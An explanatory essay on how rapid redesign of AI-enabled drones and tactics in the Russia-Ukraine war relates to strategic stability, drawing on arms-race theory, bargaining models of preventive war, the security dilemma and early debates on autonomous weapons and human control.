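# Repeated redesign of AI weapons and tactics, and its effect on strategic stability

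## What an adaptation cycle, strategic stability and human control are

Armed forces have always changed their weapons and methods in response to the enemy, a process called military adaptation. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies now redesign small drones, their software and the tactics for flying them within weeks. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this contest an "adaptation battle". Some analysts worry that such rapid change could weaken strategic stability, a concern since the early Cold War, by pushing rival powers towards war, above all nuclear war. A newer worry is that people will make fewer and fewer decisions as machines learn to find and attack targets.

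### One exchange of moves

In late 2022 a Ukrainian unit near Donetsk flew Mavics, small Chinese-made commercial camera drones, with almost no interference. One of its officers told Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, that one Mavic survived for six months of scouting and dropping munitions. In January 2023 the unit moved to Huliaipole, in the Zaporizhzhia region, and encountered Russian jamming, which blocks the radio or satellite signals that a weapon needs. Within two weeks it had lost three Mavics to jamming and other causes, and a larger drone had crashed. The crews began to choose launch positions by signal strength.

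Engineers later removed the need for the radio link. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. Others have machine-vision guidance, in which onboard image recognition keeps the drone on its target after the link fails. Breaking Defense (2025), a trade publication, describes versions that fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves, where an ordinary drone would crash if jamming cut its signal. According to The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Russian defences have more trouble stopping longer-range drones that lock on this way.

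The camera drone, the jammer and the self-guiding drone were each an innovation stage: a new weapon, software version or tactic that changes what a force can do until the enemy answers it. Countermeasure time is the time from a capability's first use until the enemy has an answer that works. It is rarely a single number. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, dates Russia's truck-mounted jammers and Ukraine's first fixes for them to 2022. The unit near Donetsk was still flying undisturbed late that year, so an answer that works on one stretch of front may take months to reach another.

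First use also differs from wide use, since a capability can exist for a long time before it alters many battles. Breaking Defense reports that of the nearly two million drones Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, or about half of one percent.

### How the cycle runs

An adaptation cycle is the loop that runs from a need soldiers see in combat, through design, testing and fielding, to the enemy's response and the next need.

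An adaptation cycle starts with a report from the front that something has stopped working or that there is a new opportunity. In Ukraine the armed forces are both the main user of new equipment and the main source of feedback on it, and Kostiuk and colleagues credit them with keeping designs changing daily. The next step is a prototype. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes engineers who live with the units and work directly with private companies on cheap radio and fibre-optic controls, so the engineer who hears a complaint often alters the drone too.

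Trials take place both in combat and at test centres. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the service that specialises in drones, is setting up a centre to test counter-drone equipment and report the results to developers, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. The institute also reports that several services develop their own defences against drones and that no single body is responsible for the result.

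Many good ideas stall at the fielding stage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes a description of a system in which a product can go from prototype to the front within weeks. That speed applies to the first units to receive it, and supplying a whole army takes longer. Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones from 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity. Russia saw the idea and, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, began to expand production in November 2024. Ukraine is also limited by money, and can afford only about a third of what its factories could build. GIS Reports infers from captured hardware and intercepted messages that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but deploys in volume once a concept has worked.

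Once a new weapon is in the field, crews report its faults and the enemy studies the wreckage. Both armies block and copy each other's new capabilities. Losses then rise again, someone reports a new need, and the cycle restarts. Breaking Defense reported that experts at an electronic-warfare conference thought equipment needed upgrading about every eight weeks.

Not every part of a weapon changes at that pace. An enemy can copy hardware in weeks, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Hardware also depends on parts, and China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese parts in the first year of the war, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the share had fallen to around 38 percent by 2025.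 Modular design helps somewhat, because crews can turn a strike drone into a scout or a radio relay by swapping one component.

Software is easier to reuse than an airframe, since developers can fit the same guidance module to many kinds of drone. It is also harder to steal, because encryption slows an enemy who has captured the chip. For this reason, CSIS expects a lead in software to last longer than a lead in airframes.

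Training data, the images from which recognition software learns, form a separate layer from hardware and code. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they can retrain them quickly on new combat footage, because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. A drone can therefore get worse at recognizing targets while its hardware and code stay the same, because the targets no longer look like the ones in its training images.

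Tactics can change overnight. Infantry on both sides, for instance, now move in groups of two or three to avoid being a worthwhile target. Spreading a tactic through an army depends on training. CSIS found that soldiers learn to operate drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that training cycles cannot be shortened. These findings probably concern different people. Automation makes the operator's job easier to learn, but it does little to help the teams who have to devise the next change.

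### Strategic stability, strict and wide

In its strict sense, strategic stability concerns nuclear weapons. In June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to define it as a lack of incentives for a nuclear strike, and promised to seek treaties that would remove incentives to strike first (Troitskiy, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2021). Writers on the subject usually divide it into crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to build new weapons because a rival may do so. Kurita states the same two conditions for nuclear arms in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

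Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If one country's missiles would not survive a surprise attack, its leaders have a reason to fire them in a crisis before they lose them. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to fire even earlier. If enough missiles would survive on both sides, each country can wait without losing the ability to retaliate.

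James Acton, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are one problem on different timescales. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines had come unusually near the American east coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them. This response to vulnerability took hours or days. Over years, a government with the same fear builds more missiles, or ones that are harder to find.

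In its wider sense, strategic stability means a balance between rivals in which neither wants to upset the peace. Edward Warner, an American arms negotiator whom Acton cites, noted that people use the term to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and sometimes peaceful relations in general. Christopher Ford, in the New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, wants a broader definition because the nuclear one leaves out too many of the reasons states fight.

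Acton disagrees for a practical reason. A government that fears a nuclear first strike can be reassured by better-protected missiles, more reliable early warning and dependable communication with the other capital. A weak state that relies on nuclear threats because its army is outmatched needs something else, perhaps a more even conventional balance. If one word covers both cases, readers can't easily tell which remedy a proposal offers. This argument is persuasive for analysis, but the strict definition leaves out a real danger, as Acton acknowledges. Leaders who are losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to make the winning side stop, even if they don't fear a nuclear first strike.

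The strict definition also leaves out preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects the balance to worsen later. In November 1950, an American intelligence estimate quoted in Colby and Gerson warned that Moscow might provoke a war while its relative strength was greatest, around 1952. To cover these dangers, strategic stability can be defined as a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first or to start a war it would rather avoid.

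### Why a battlefield advantage may leave stability untouched

Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent by 2025. Much of this increase came from first-person view (FPV) drones, which are small, steered through an onboard camera, and often used only once.

Yet an FPV drone can destroy a column of vehicles, weakening an opponent at the front, without reducing that opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Acton's test is whether a conventional weapon could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. A drone with a range of some tens of kilometres normally cannot reach a missile silo, let alone a submarine at sea.

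Experience so far fits this. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, observes that new weapons in Ukraine have been useful in battle and have not yet contributed to nuclear escalation. It suggests that this may be a case of the stability-instability paradox, in which each side feels freer to hurt the other by lesser means because both fear nuclear war. But this is only one war, and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration was seriously concerned that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon.

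The roundtable is generally pessimistic about the coming years. It describes how AI-assisted surveillance, combined with swarms of long-range autonomous weapons, could put even mobile missiles and submarines at some risk. It also points to satellites and communication networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might hit one of these to win a conventional battle, and the victim might read the attack as the start of a nuclear one. Stability therefore depends more on what a weapon can reach, and what relies on its target, than on how new or effective the weapon is.

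### What a person still decides

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, begins by noting that no one can agree on what the term means. British policy in 2017, for example, reserved it for machines able to understand a commander's broader intent, so a weapon that is autonomous under the US definition could have counted as only automated under the British one.

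*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, avoids part of this dispute by looking at one function at a time. Letting a drone navigate by itself raises few legal or ethical problems, but letting it pick its own targets raises many. For any such function, a person can have one of three relationships to the machine.

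Specialists call a weapon "human in the loop" when a person approves each attack. The machine can search, track and steer, but a person chooses the target. The directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous.

A person may instead supervise the weapon, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). Close-in defences against incoming missiles are the standard example. They fire automatically when there is too little time for anyone to respond.

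In other cases, a person only sets limits beforehand ("out of the loop"). With some loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they detect something to attack, people decide the area, the duration and the category of target before the weapon detects any particular target.

A small software change can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator has selected. Selecting only a model of tank does not count as selecting a target, so a drone becomes autonomous if an update lets it attack any tank of a given type that it comes across, even if its airframe is unchanged. The directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon, or the countermeasures it will face, change substantially. It requires designs that allow "appropriate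 levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every attack. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should also cover the software that collects sensor data and assigns targets to many drones at once, because that software may soon choose what to strike. The study reports that a typical strike by one FPV drone now takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander still makes that decision if software replaces the pilot, but not if software chooses the target.

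Human control is a person's ability to understand, decide and stop what a weapon does in time to affect the outcome. Having a person somewhere in the chain is not enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken this control. An operator who approves every suggestion within seconds decides very little, despite being formally in the loop.

For any new weapon, update or tactic, we can therefore ask whether it changed anyone's incentive to strike first or escalate, and whether it changed what a person decides. The machine-vision drone in the opening exchange doesn't change those incentives as long as it hunts vehicles near the front. The operator still chooses its target, but once jamming has cut the link, nobody can decide to call it back.

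## 1958 to 1999: whether races in new kinds of weapon lead to war

In *Arms Races* (1958), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that a race in new kinds of weapon is less likely to end in war than a race in numbers. Many people in the early Cold War believed that arms races inevitably lead to war, and governments feared that a rival would gain a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough. Huntington thought the fear of breakthroughs had little basis. An adaptation cycle is a very fast race in new weapons, so if he was right, today's pace of redesign might be reassuring. Later writers accepted parts of his argument but found several ways in which a new weapon can give someone a reason to attack.

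### Why Huntington preferred races in quality

Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions. A race is quantitative when each side builds more of the weapons it already has, and qualitative when each side replaces them with new and more effective ones. Most races involve some of both.

He preferred qualitative races mainly because nobody keeps a lead in them for long. When two states race in numbers, the one with more money and determination usually pulls ahead for good, and the one falling behind may decide to fight while it still has a chance. A new type of weapon makes much of the old stock obsolete, so both sides start again from roughly the same point. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon and a race in quality to a series of "hundred yard dashes". The faster the innovation, the more equal the two sides remain, and he assumed that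 equal states are less likely to fight.

His best example was the rivalry between the French and British navies. For nearly a century the French navy had been about two-thirds as strong as the British. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun warship with a screw propeller, and Britain had nothing to match it for two years. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line, although Britain still had far more sailing ships. Britain then outbuilt France in steam, but France had already started on ironclads, which had metal armour. In May 1861 France had 15 ironclads built or under construction and Britain had seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, by 19 to 13, and the navies were back to their old ratio. France had twice cancelled out a British lead that it could never have overcome in wooden ships, and the two countries had not gone to war.

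The stronger side therefore has to choose between introducing a weapon that makes its own arsenal obsolete and risking that a rival introduces it first. In 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed the Dreadnought, a battleship armed entirely with big guns, which would make every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. By 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, but it had authorized only 12 of the new type to Germany's nine. Many in Britain thought Fisher had thrown away a huge advantage. Huntington thought Fisher was right, because other navies were already moving towards the same design and somebody was going to build it. Germany never got beyond 64 percent of British strength in the new ships, but if it had introduced a still newer type in 1909, Britain would have had to start again.

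Huntington had two further reasons. The first was that rivals tend to invent the same things at about the same time, because separate laboratories working on the same problem often reach the same answer. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. The second was that a new weapon took several years to go from design to mass production, so the rival would hear of it and start its own programme before the inventor could benefit. This second reason may not apply to software, which an army can copy to thousands of weapons much faster than it can build a fleet.

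His other reason was about public opinion. In a race in numbers, governments take more and more money and people out of civilian life, and stir up hostility to the enemy to justify the sacrifice. A race in quality mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. Scientists and specialist firms do most of the competing, and most of the population is little involved.

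The historical record gives him some support, but less than it first appears to. He listed 13 arms races since 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor labelled each race as one in numbers, in quality or in both. Leaving aside the US-Soviet race, which was still going on, four of the six races purely in numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six that had a qualitative element. However, four of those five races ended in the same war, the Second World War. The list also counts the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before Britain and Germany went to war.

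Huntington's argument also has an internal problem. His other general rule was that war is most likely early in an arms race, when the balance is shifting quickly and the challenged state may attack before it is too late. Yet he wrote that rapid innovation means arms races are "always beginning, never ending", which should make them more dangerous if the beginning is the dangerous part. He could reply that rivals get used to competing, and that only the original political challenge comes as a shock. That is plausible for steady increases in army size, but less convincing for new weapons, which do not arrive on a schedule.

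### A test on the US-Soviet record

Colonel Richard Jennings, a US Army officer at the National War College, tested the argument on the US-Soviet arms race, which was still under way. In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), he first defined a quantitative race as one in which spending, troops or weapons grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, with a matching increase by the rival. In a qualitative race, new weapons had to make the old ones obsolete about every five years.

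By these measures, the superpowers raced intensely in numbers of weapons from 1949 to 1953 and possibly again from 1961 to 1968. Over the whole period, the race became more about the quality of weapons. Strategic offensive weapons went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, from the first atomic bombers to missiles with several separately aimed warheads. American fear of the Soviet Union declined over the same years, with some interruptions. In 1960, more than half of Americans polled thought a peaceful settlement with the Russians was impossible, compared with between 11 and 38 percent in the early 1970s.

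Jennings concluded that the record gave Huntington only qualified support, because other things could explain the calm. The Soviet Union had to station forces on its border with China, and each superpower could by then destroy the other. The effect of nuclear vulnerability is particularly hard to separate from that of the race, since some of the new weapons that made the race qualitative also made retaliation harder to prevent. The superpowers also did not fight each other directly while they were racing in numbers. The case shows that a long qualitative race can end without war, but not that a quantitative race would have been more likely to lead to one.

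The distinction between races in new kinds of weapon and races in numbers was also becoming less clear. A missile with ten warheads is a new kind of weapon, but it also multiplies the number of targets one missile can hit. Jennings noted that each major invention sets off a smaller race in numbers as both sides try to stockpile it.

### Numbers as insurance against a breakthrough

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, the economists Intriligator and Brito (1984) contradicted Huntington's advice. Using a mathematical model of a missile war between two nuclear states, they concluded that the build-up in numbers during the 1960s and 1970s had made war less likely and had protected each side against improvements in the other's weapons. A qualitative race, by contrast, could promote crisis instability.

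Suppose, for example, that a state's threat to retaliate is credible only if at least 50 of its 100 missiles would survive an attack. If the enemy can destroy 40 percent of them, 60 survive and the state can wait. If better accuracy lets the enemy destroy 80 percent, only 20 survive, and in a crisis the state has a reason to fire before it loses them. A state with 500 missiles would still have 100 left after losing 80 percent, which is more than the 50 it needs.

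Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that these results rest on questionable assumptions about when a state would attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. With different assumptions, he found that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. In one of his alternative models, mutual deterrence could be impossible at every level of armament. Intriligator and Brito replied that any model's results depend on its assumptions and can change dramatically with them. The reply is fair, but it also means that a government can't use the model alone to decide how many missiles to build.

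The insurance argument does expose a gap in Huntington's reasoning. He was mainly interested in which side was ahead. A navy that fell behind in ironclads usually had time to build more, but a state whose nuclear force cannot survive a surprise attack may have none. Two states with equal forces can both be vulnerable to such an attack, and their equality then does nothing to reduce the pressure to fire first. The same issue returns in 2025 and 2026 with conventional weapons that might threaten nuclear forces.

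### How effort depends on who is ahead

If each new weapon starts a new race, states have to decide how much effort to put into each one. Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) modelled this kind of competition as a race with stages, such as building a working prototype and then a weapon that troops can use. In the model, a state's effort depends on whether it is ahead or behind.

A state that is behind may spend more, because catching up at the next stage would restore the balance. If it is very far behind, it may decide that more spending would be wasted and look for a different race to enter. The leader can slow down to save money, or press on so that its rival never draws level.

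The naval cases fit this reasoning fairly well. France had little hope of matching Britain in sailing ships, so it put its effort into steam and then iron. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain's rule was never to introduce a design that would make its own fleet obsolete, but to build as fast as it could once another country introduced one. Jennings similarly advised the US government that it could introduce new weapons at a measured pace where it was ahead, but needed an all-out effort where the Soviet Union had jumped ahead in something critical. He added that the best time to introduce a revolutionary weapon may be just after the enemy has finished a huge build-up of the old kind.

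The state that leads an arms race has the most reason to go to war if it expects to lose its lead later and believes it can win before then. Huntington's example was the 1930s, when Germany rearmed while Britain and France at first did little and then made a frantic effort to catch up. He argued that a state in Germany's position sees the other side's late rearmament as preparation for war, and will normally risk or provoke a war while it can still benefit from its recent gains.

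However, governments rarely know exactly how far along a rival is, so a state that is ahead may think it is behind, or the reverse. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that scholars of international relations have largely neglected incomplete information in races for powerful new technologies. He distinguishes these races from buildups of existing weapons, partly because a new technology could suddenly and greatly increase one state's power.

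Some evidence also suggests that states respond to each other less than such models imply. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) examined the forecasts that two American defence secretaries had given Congress and found that, after the brief "missile gap" scare, officials regularly underestimated how many offensive weapons the Soviet Union would build. This counts against the theory that exaggerated fears drove the race. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, also reports that the best-informed Cold War studies did not find a close link between one side's actions and the other's reactions. Jennings's own figures show Soviet spending still rising after 1968, when American spending fell. A model of a race in stages is therefore useful for working out what states have reason to do, but it describes their actual behaviour less reliably.

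### Preventive war as a failed bargain

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) helps explain why a state might fight because of a weapon that its rival does not have yet. War is costly for both sides, so there should be some division of whatever they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. Fearon identified two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to agree on one. They may know things about their own strength and resolve that the other side doesn't, and have reasons to mislead it. Or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep to the agreement later.

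Preventive war comes from a rising state's inability to make a credible promise that it won't exploit its future strength. Both the rising and the declining state would like such a guarantee, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may then attack, even though both would have been better off with a deal that held.

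A simple example makes the condition exact. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One of them is strong now but expects to decline. If it fights now, it wins with probability p1, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. The war does damage worth c to the declining state, so fighting is worth 2p1 − c to it on average.

If it keeps the peace, the most that the rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the declining state can expect only p2, its chance of winning a war by then, because a stronger rival has no reason to give it more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2, and the declining state fights if:

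2p1 − c > 1 + p2

Suppose that p1 is 0.8 and c is 0.1. If the rival is about to gain a lasting advantage that cuts p2 to 0.2, war is worth 1.5 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 1.2, so it attacks even if its rival offers it everything available today.

Now suppose the second period lasts a year and the rival's new weapon works for only one month before a countermeasure restores the old balance. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.2 for one month and 0.8 for the other eleven, an average of 0.75. War is still worth 1.5, but peace can now be worth as much as 1.75, so a deal is possible.

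With these numbers, the turning point is a p2 of 0.5. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is not enough to cause a war, because the rival can make up for it with a generous offer today. The drop has to be large and lasting. This gives some support to Huntington's view, though he didn't state the reason in these terms. If every advantage soon disappears, a state has less to gain by fighting to stop its rival from getting one.

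The example makes the strong assumption that one war settles both periods. Real wars often leave the loser able to recover and rearm. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind have not explained how fighting solves the problem of promises unless it destroys one of the states. A war that only delays the rival's rise is worth less than 1.5, which makes peace easier to keep.

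### Advantages that expire

The average of 0.75 also hides a danger. During the one month in which the new weapon works, the rival is stronger and knows that its strength won't last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses a state in this position. To avoid war, the temporarily weaker side must promise its rival as much as the rival could take by force, but it will want to break that promise when it recovers. The rival can foresee this, so it uses its power "while it still has the chance".

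With the same toy numbers, the rival does much better by attacking than by waiting. If the whole prize for that year is worth 1 and the rival has a 0.8 chance of winning if it attacks during its good month, then attacking, at a cost of 0.1, is worth 0.7. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize for one month and 0.2 of it for the other eleven, or about 0.27 in total. The other state can work this out too, so it can no longer count on an average chance of 0.75. If it expects an attack in its bad month, its prospects fall back to 0.2 at best, and it again has its original reason to start a preventive war.

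So short-lived advantages weaken one motive for war and may create another. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the advantage lasts long enough to decide the war. If a war would take years, a month's advantage barely moves the rival's chance of winning from its average of 0.25. Attacking is then worth only about 0.15 after subtracting the losses from fighting, so the rival does better by keeping the peace. An advantage that lasts for weeks may help an army take a town in a war already under way, but it gives a government much less reason to start a war, unless that war could be over in a few weeks. A surprise attack on an enemy's nuclear missiles is the extreme case, because the decisive part could be over in less than an hour.

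Powell shows that preventive war and pre-emptive attack, in which a state strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to, come from the same basic mechanism. If striking first brings a big advantage, a state that holds back hands that advantage to its opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev, explaining Powell's result, write that this is equivalent to a large and rapid shift in power. In a crisis, the shift happens over hours instead of years.

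Some states have given in to the temptation to attack before a rival grew stronger, but others have not. Huntington regarded Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as partly preventive, because an American shipbuilding programme was going to end Japan's naval superiority in the western Pacific. He also thought Egypt's rearmament with Soviet weapons was one factor in Israel's attack in 1956. By contrast, France did not attack Britain during the few years when its ironclad fleet equalled or surpassed Britain's. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, although a small group of Americans argued for doing so. Before 1914, British officials talked about destroying the German fleet in harbour, but their government never seriously considered it.

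A temporary lead is not enough to cause a war. The leading state also needs a serious grievance, confidence in a quick victory and a belief that waiting will make things worse. Still, Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, thought the essay his federation reprinted had overlooked the danger of a temporary lead. If the Soviet Union ever gained a technological lead, he wrote, its leaders might take greater risks before the West could catch up.

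### When nobody can tell attack from defence

These calculations assume that each state knows what the other's weapons are for, but often it doesn't. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, did much to develop the idea of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he asked whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether other states can tell weapons meant for attack from weapons meant for defence. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressive state reveals its intentions by buying offensive ones. If they can't, almost any purchase looks threatening. The situation is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

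The purpose of a border fortress is easy to judge because the fortress cannot move, but a small drone's purpose is much harder to judge because a swapped component or a software update can change it. The first warnings about autonomous weapons, between 2012 and 2021, covered this problem. Rapid redesign makes it worse, because what an inspector or spy learns about a weapon today may be out of date next month.

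Wars can also start for reasons other than fear. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, contrasts two theories with very different policy implications. In the spiral model, each side arms because it misreads the other's defensive measures, and reassurance can break the cycle. In deterrence theory, wars start because a state fails to make credible threats against an aggressor. The outbreak of war in 1914 seems to fit the spiral model, although Jervis warns that the history is disputed. British conciliation of Germany in the 1930s supports deterrence theory. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that we should judge an arms build-up by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself, since a state in a dangerous situation may have no better option than to arm.

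Jervis also points out that early arms-control theorists concentrated on the advantage of striking first and on how likely each side thought war was, but said little about what each side expected from a future at peace. In the toy example that expectation is p2, and it can change the decision even if the weapons stay the same. A state that can live with its likely future has less reason to gamble on a temporary advantage. Jervis thought the arms-control successes under Gorbachev owed more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to new technology or shifts in the balance of power.

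## 2012 to 2021: first warnings about autonomous weapons and first tests

The US Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and in July 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban. Most of the debate at the time was about law and ethics, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued that people had paid too little attention to the danger that these weapons could make war between major powers more likely. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, who teaches international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They thought no army yet had such weapons in service, so they had to reason from Cold War history and experience with remotely controlled drones.

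### From easy copying to accidental war

Altmann and Sauer first argue that autonomous weapons could spread easily. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and it runs on parts that civilian companies already sell, whereas a nuclear weapon needs rare materials and a huge state programme. The price of the laser sensors in self-driving cars, for instance, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The number of countries with armed drones had risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Altmann and Sauer thought any country developing such drones could manage some degree of autonomy. They expected crude autonomous weapons to reach armed groups as well.

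The war in Ukraine suggests that they were partly right. Drones have spread quickly, but good guidance software has been harder to steal and keep up to date than they expected.

The next step is an arms race, because a drone that waits for a command over a radio link reacts more slowly than an autonomous one. A government that would prefer to keep people in charge may feel forced to give up that control. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react. But he conceded that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. Huntington had welcomed races in new kinds of weapon because they keep rivals roughly equal. In the race that Altmann and Sauer describe, equality does little to make either side safer, because both have given up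 the time they would need to correct a mistake.

Neither side could easily check how much autonomy the other had given its weapons. Autonomy might be little more than a checkbox on an operator's screen, and an army could switch it back on within minutes of an inspection. Because a weapon looks the same from outside with or without autonomy, this is a severe form of the security dilemma Jervis described.

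The third step is pressure to attack first. Autonomous weapons would keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, they could be cheap, and a swarm could attack from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones. Altmann and Sauer accepted that none of these features was radically new alone, but thought that together they would strongly reward whoever moved first. Swarms might also damage the antennas, sensors and command posts that nuclear forces rely on. That possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous even if no attacker had much confidence in such a strike.

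Later research gives this step only weak support. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research institute, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering war's economic cost or raising its political benefits, but each effect was marginal and none was guaranteed. The author also found that using robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for intervention in a hypothetical scenario, which counts somewhat against the idea that sparing soldiers' lives increases public support for war.

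In the last step, war starts by mistake. Suppose two countries have swarms close to each other during a crisis, with software that must respond to an attack in a fraction of a second. One system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket and fires, and the other side's system fires back. Neither army could have rehearsed this exchange, because neither has the other's software.

During the Cold War people had time to catch such errors, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. In 1983, Soviet early-warning computers falsely showed an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false and reported a malfunction. Nobody would have time to make that judgment if the weapons responded at machine speed.

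This argument applies only when both sides have autonomous weapons, as Altmann and Sauer say. It also assumes that governments would station swarms near each other in a crisis and let them fire without permission.

### The comparison with automated trading

In 2018, Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes. High-speed automated trading played an essential part in the crash. Exchanges' circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too fast, stopped the fall from spreading further.

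Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a second seller's, while the second seller's program charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Both programs worked as their owners intended, and the price climbed so high only because they reacted to each other.

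The analogy with trading programs holds well here, because two armies could each test their weapons carefully and still not know what would happen when the weapons interacted. But it may understate the problem. Trading programs interact every day, so firms and regulators can learn from small failures, while two rival swarms might first meet in a real crisis. If the armies update their software every few weeks, lessons from an earlier encounter may no longer apply. No authority above both states can halt the fighting. One side could program its own weapons to stop after a brief exchange, but it would lose them if the enemy's weapons kept firing.

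In other ways war is slower than trading, because a drone has to fly to its target and carries a limited number of weapons. Once the drones within range have fought, somebody has to decide whether to send more. A flash war fought to its end by machines therefore seems less likely than a sudden clash that destroys ships or kills sailors and leaves governments with little idea whether the other side intended it. Such a clash could still lead to a larger war, particularly if it damaged the communications that leaders need to resolve it.

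### Why speed and control are different problems

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by the American political scientist Horowitz, considers the speed of autonomous weapons separately from the loss of human control over them. A weapon can be fast without being outside human control, or the reverse, since a person may have chosen the target of a supersonic missile, while a loitering weapon may circle slowly for an hour before choosing its own target.

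Speed mainly affects the incentive to strike first. If a fast attack could win before the enemy responded, each side would have reason to attack first. But in a discussion reported in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that an army fighting at machine speed can also lose faster. That risk may deter a leader who isn't sure of winning.

Losing human control makes accidents more likely, but it can also make leaders more cautious. Commanders want predictable weapons, since an unpredictable one may hit their own troops or ruin their plan. Commanders who doubt that their autonomous weapons will work, and don't know how the enemy has programmed its own, have good reason not to use them to start a fight. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue in which the paper appeared, summarizes Horowitz's cautious conclusion that autonomous weapons were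 unlikely to set off a destabilizing arms race in the short term, but that their long-term effects were less clear.

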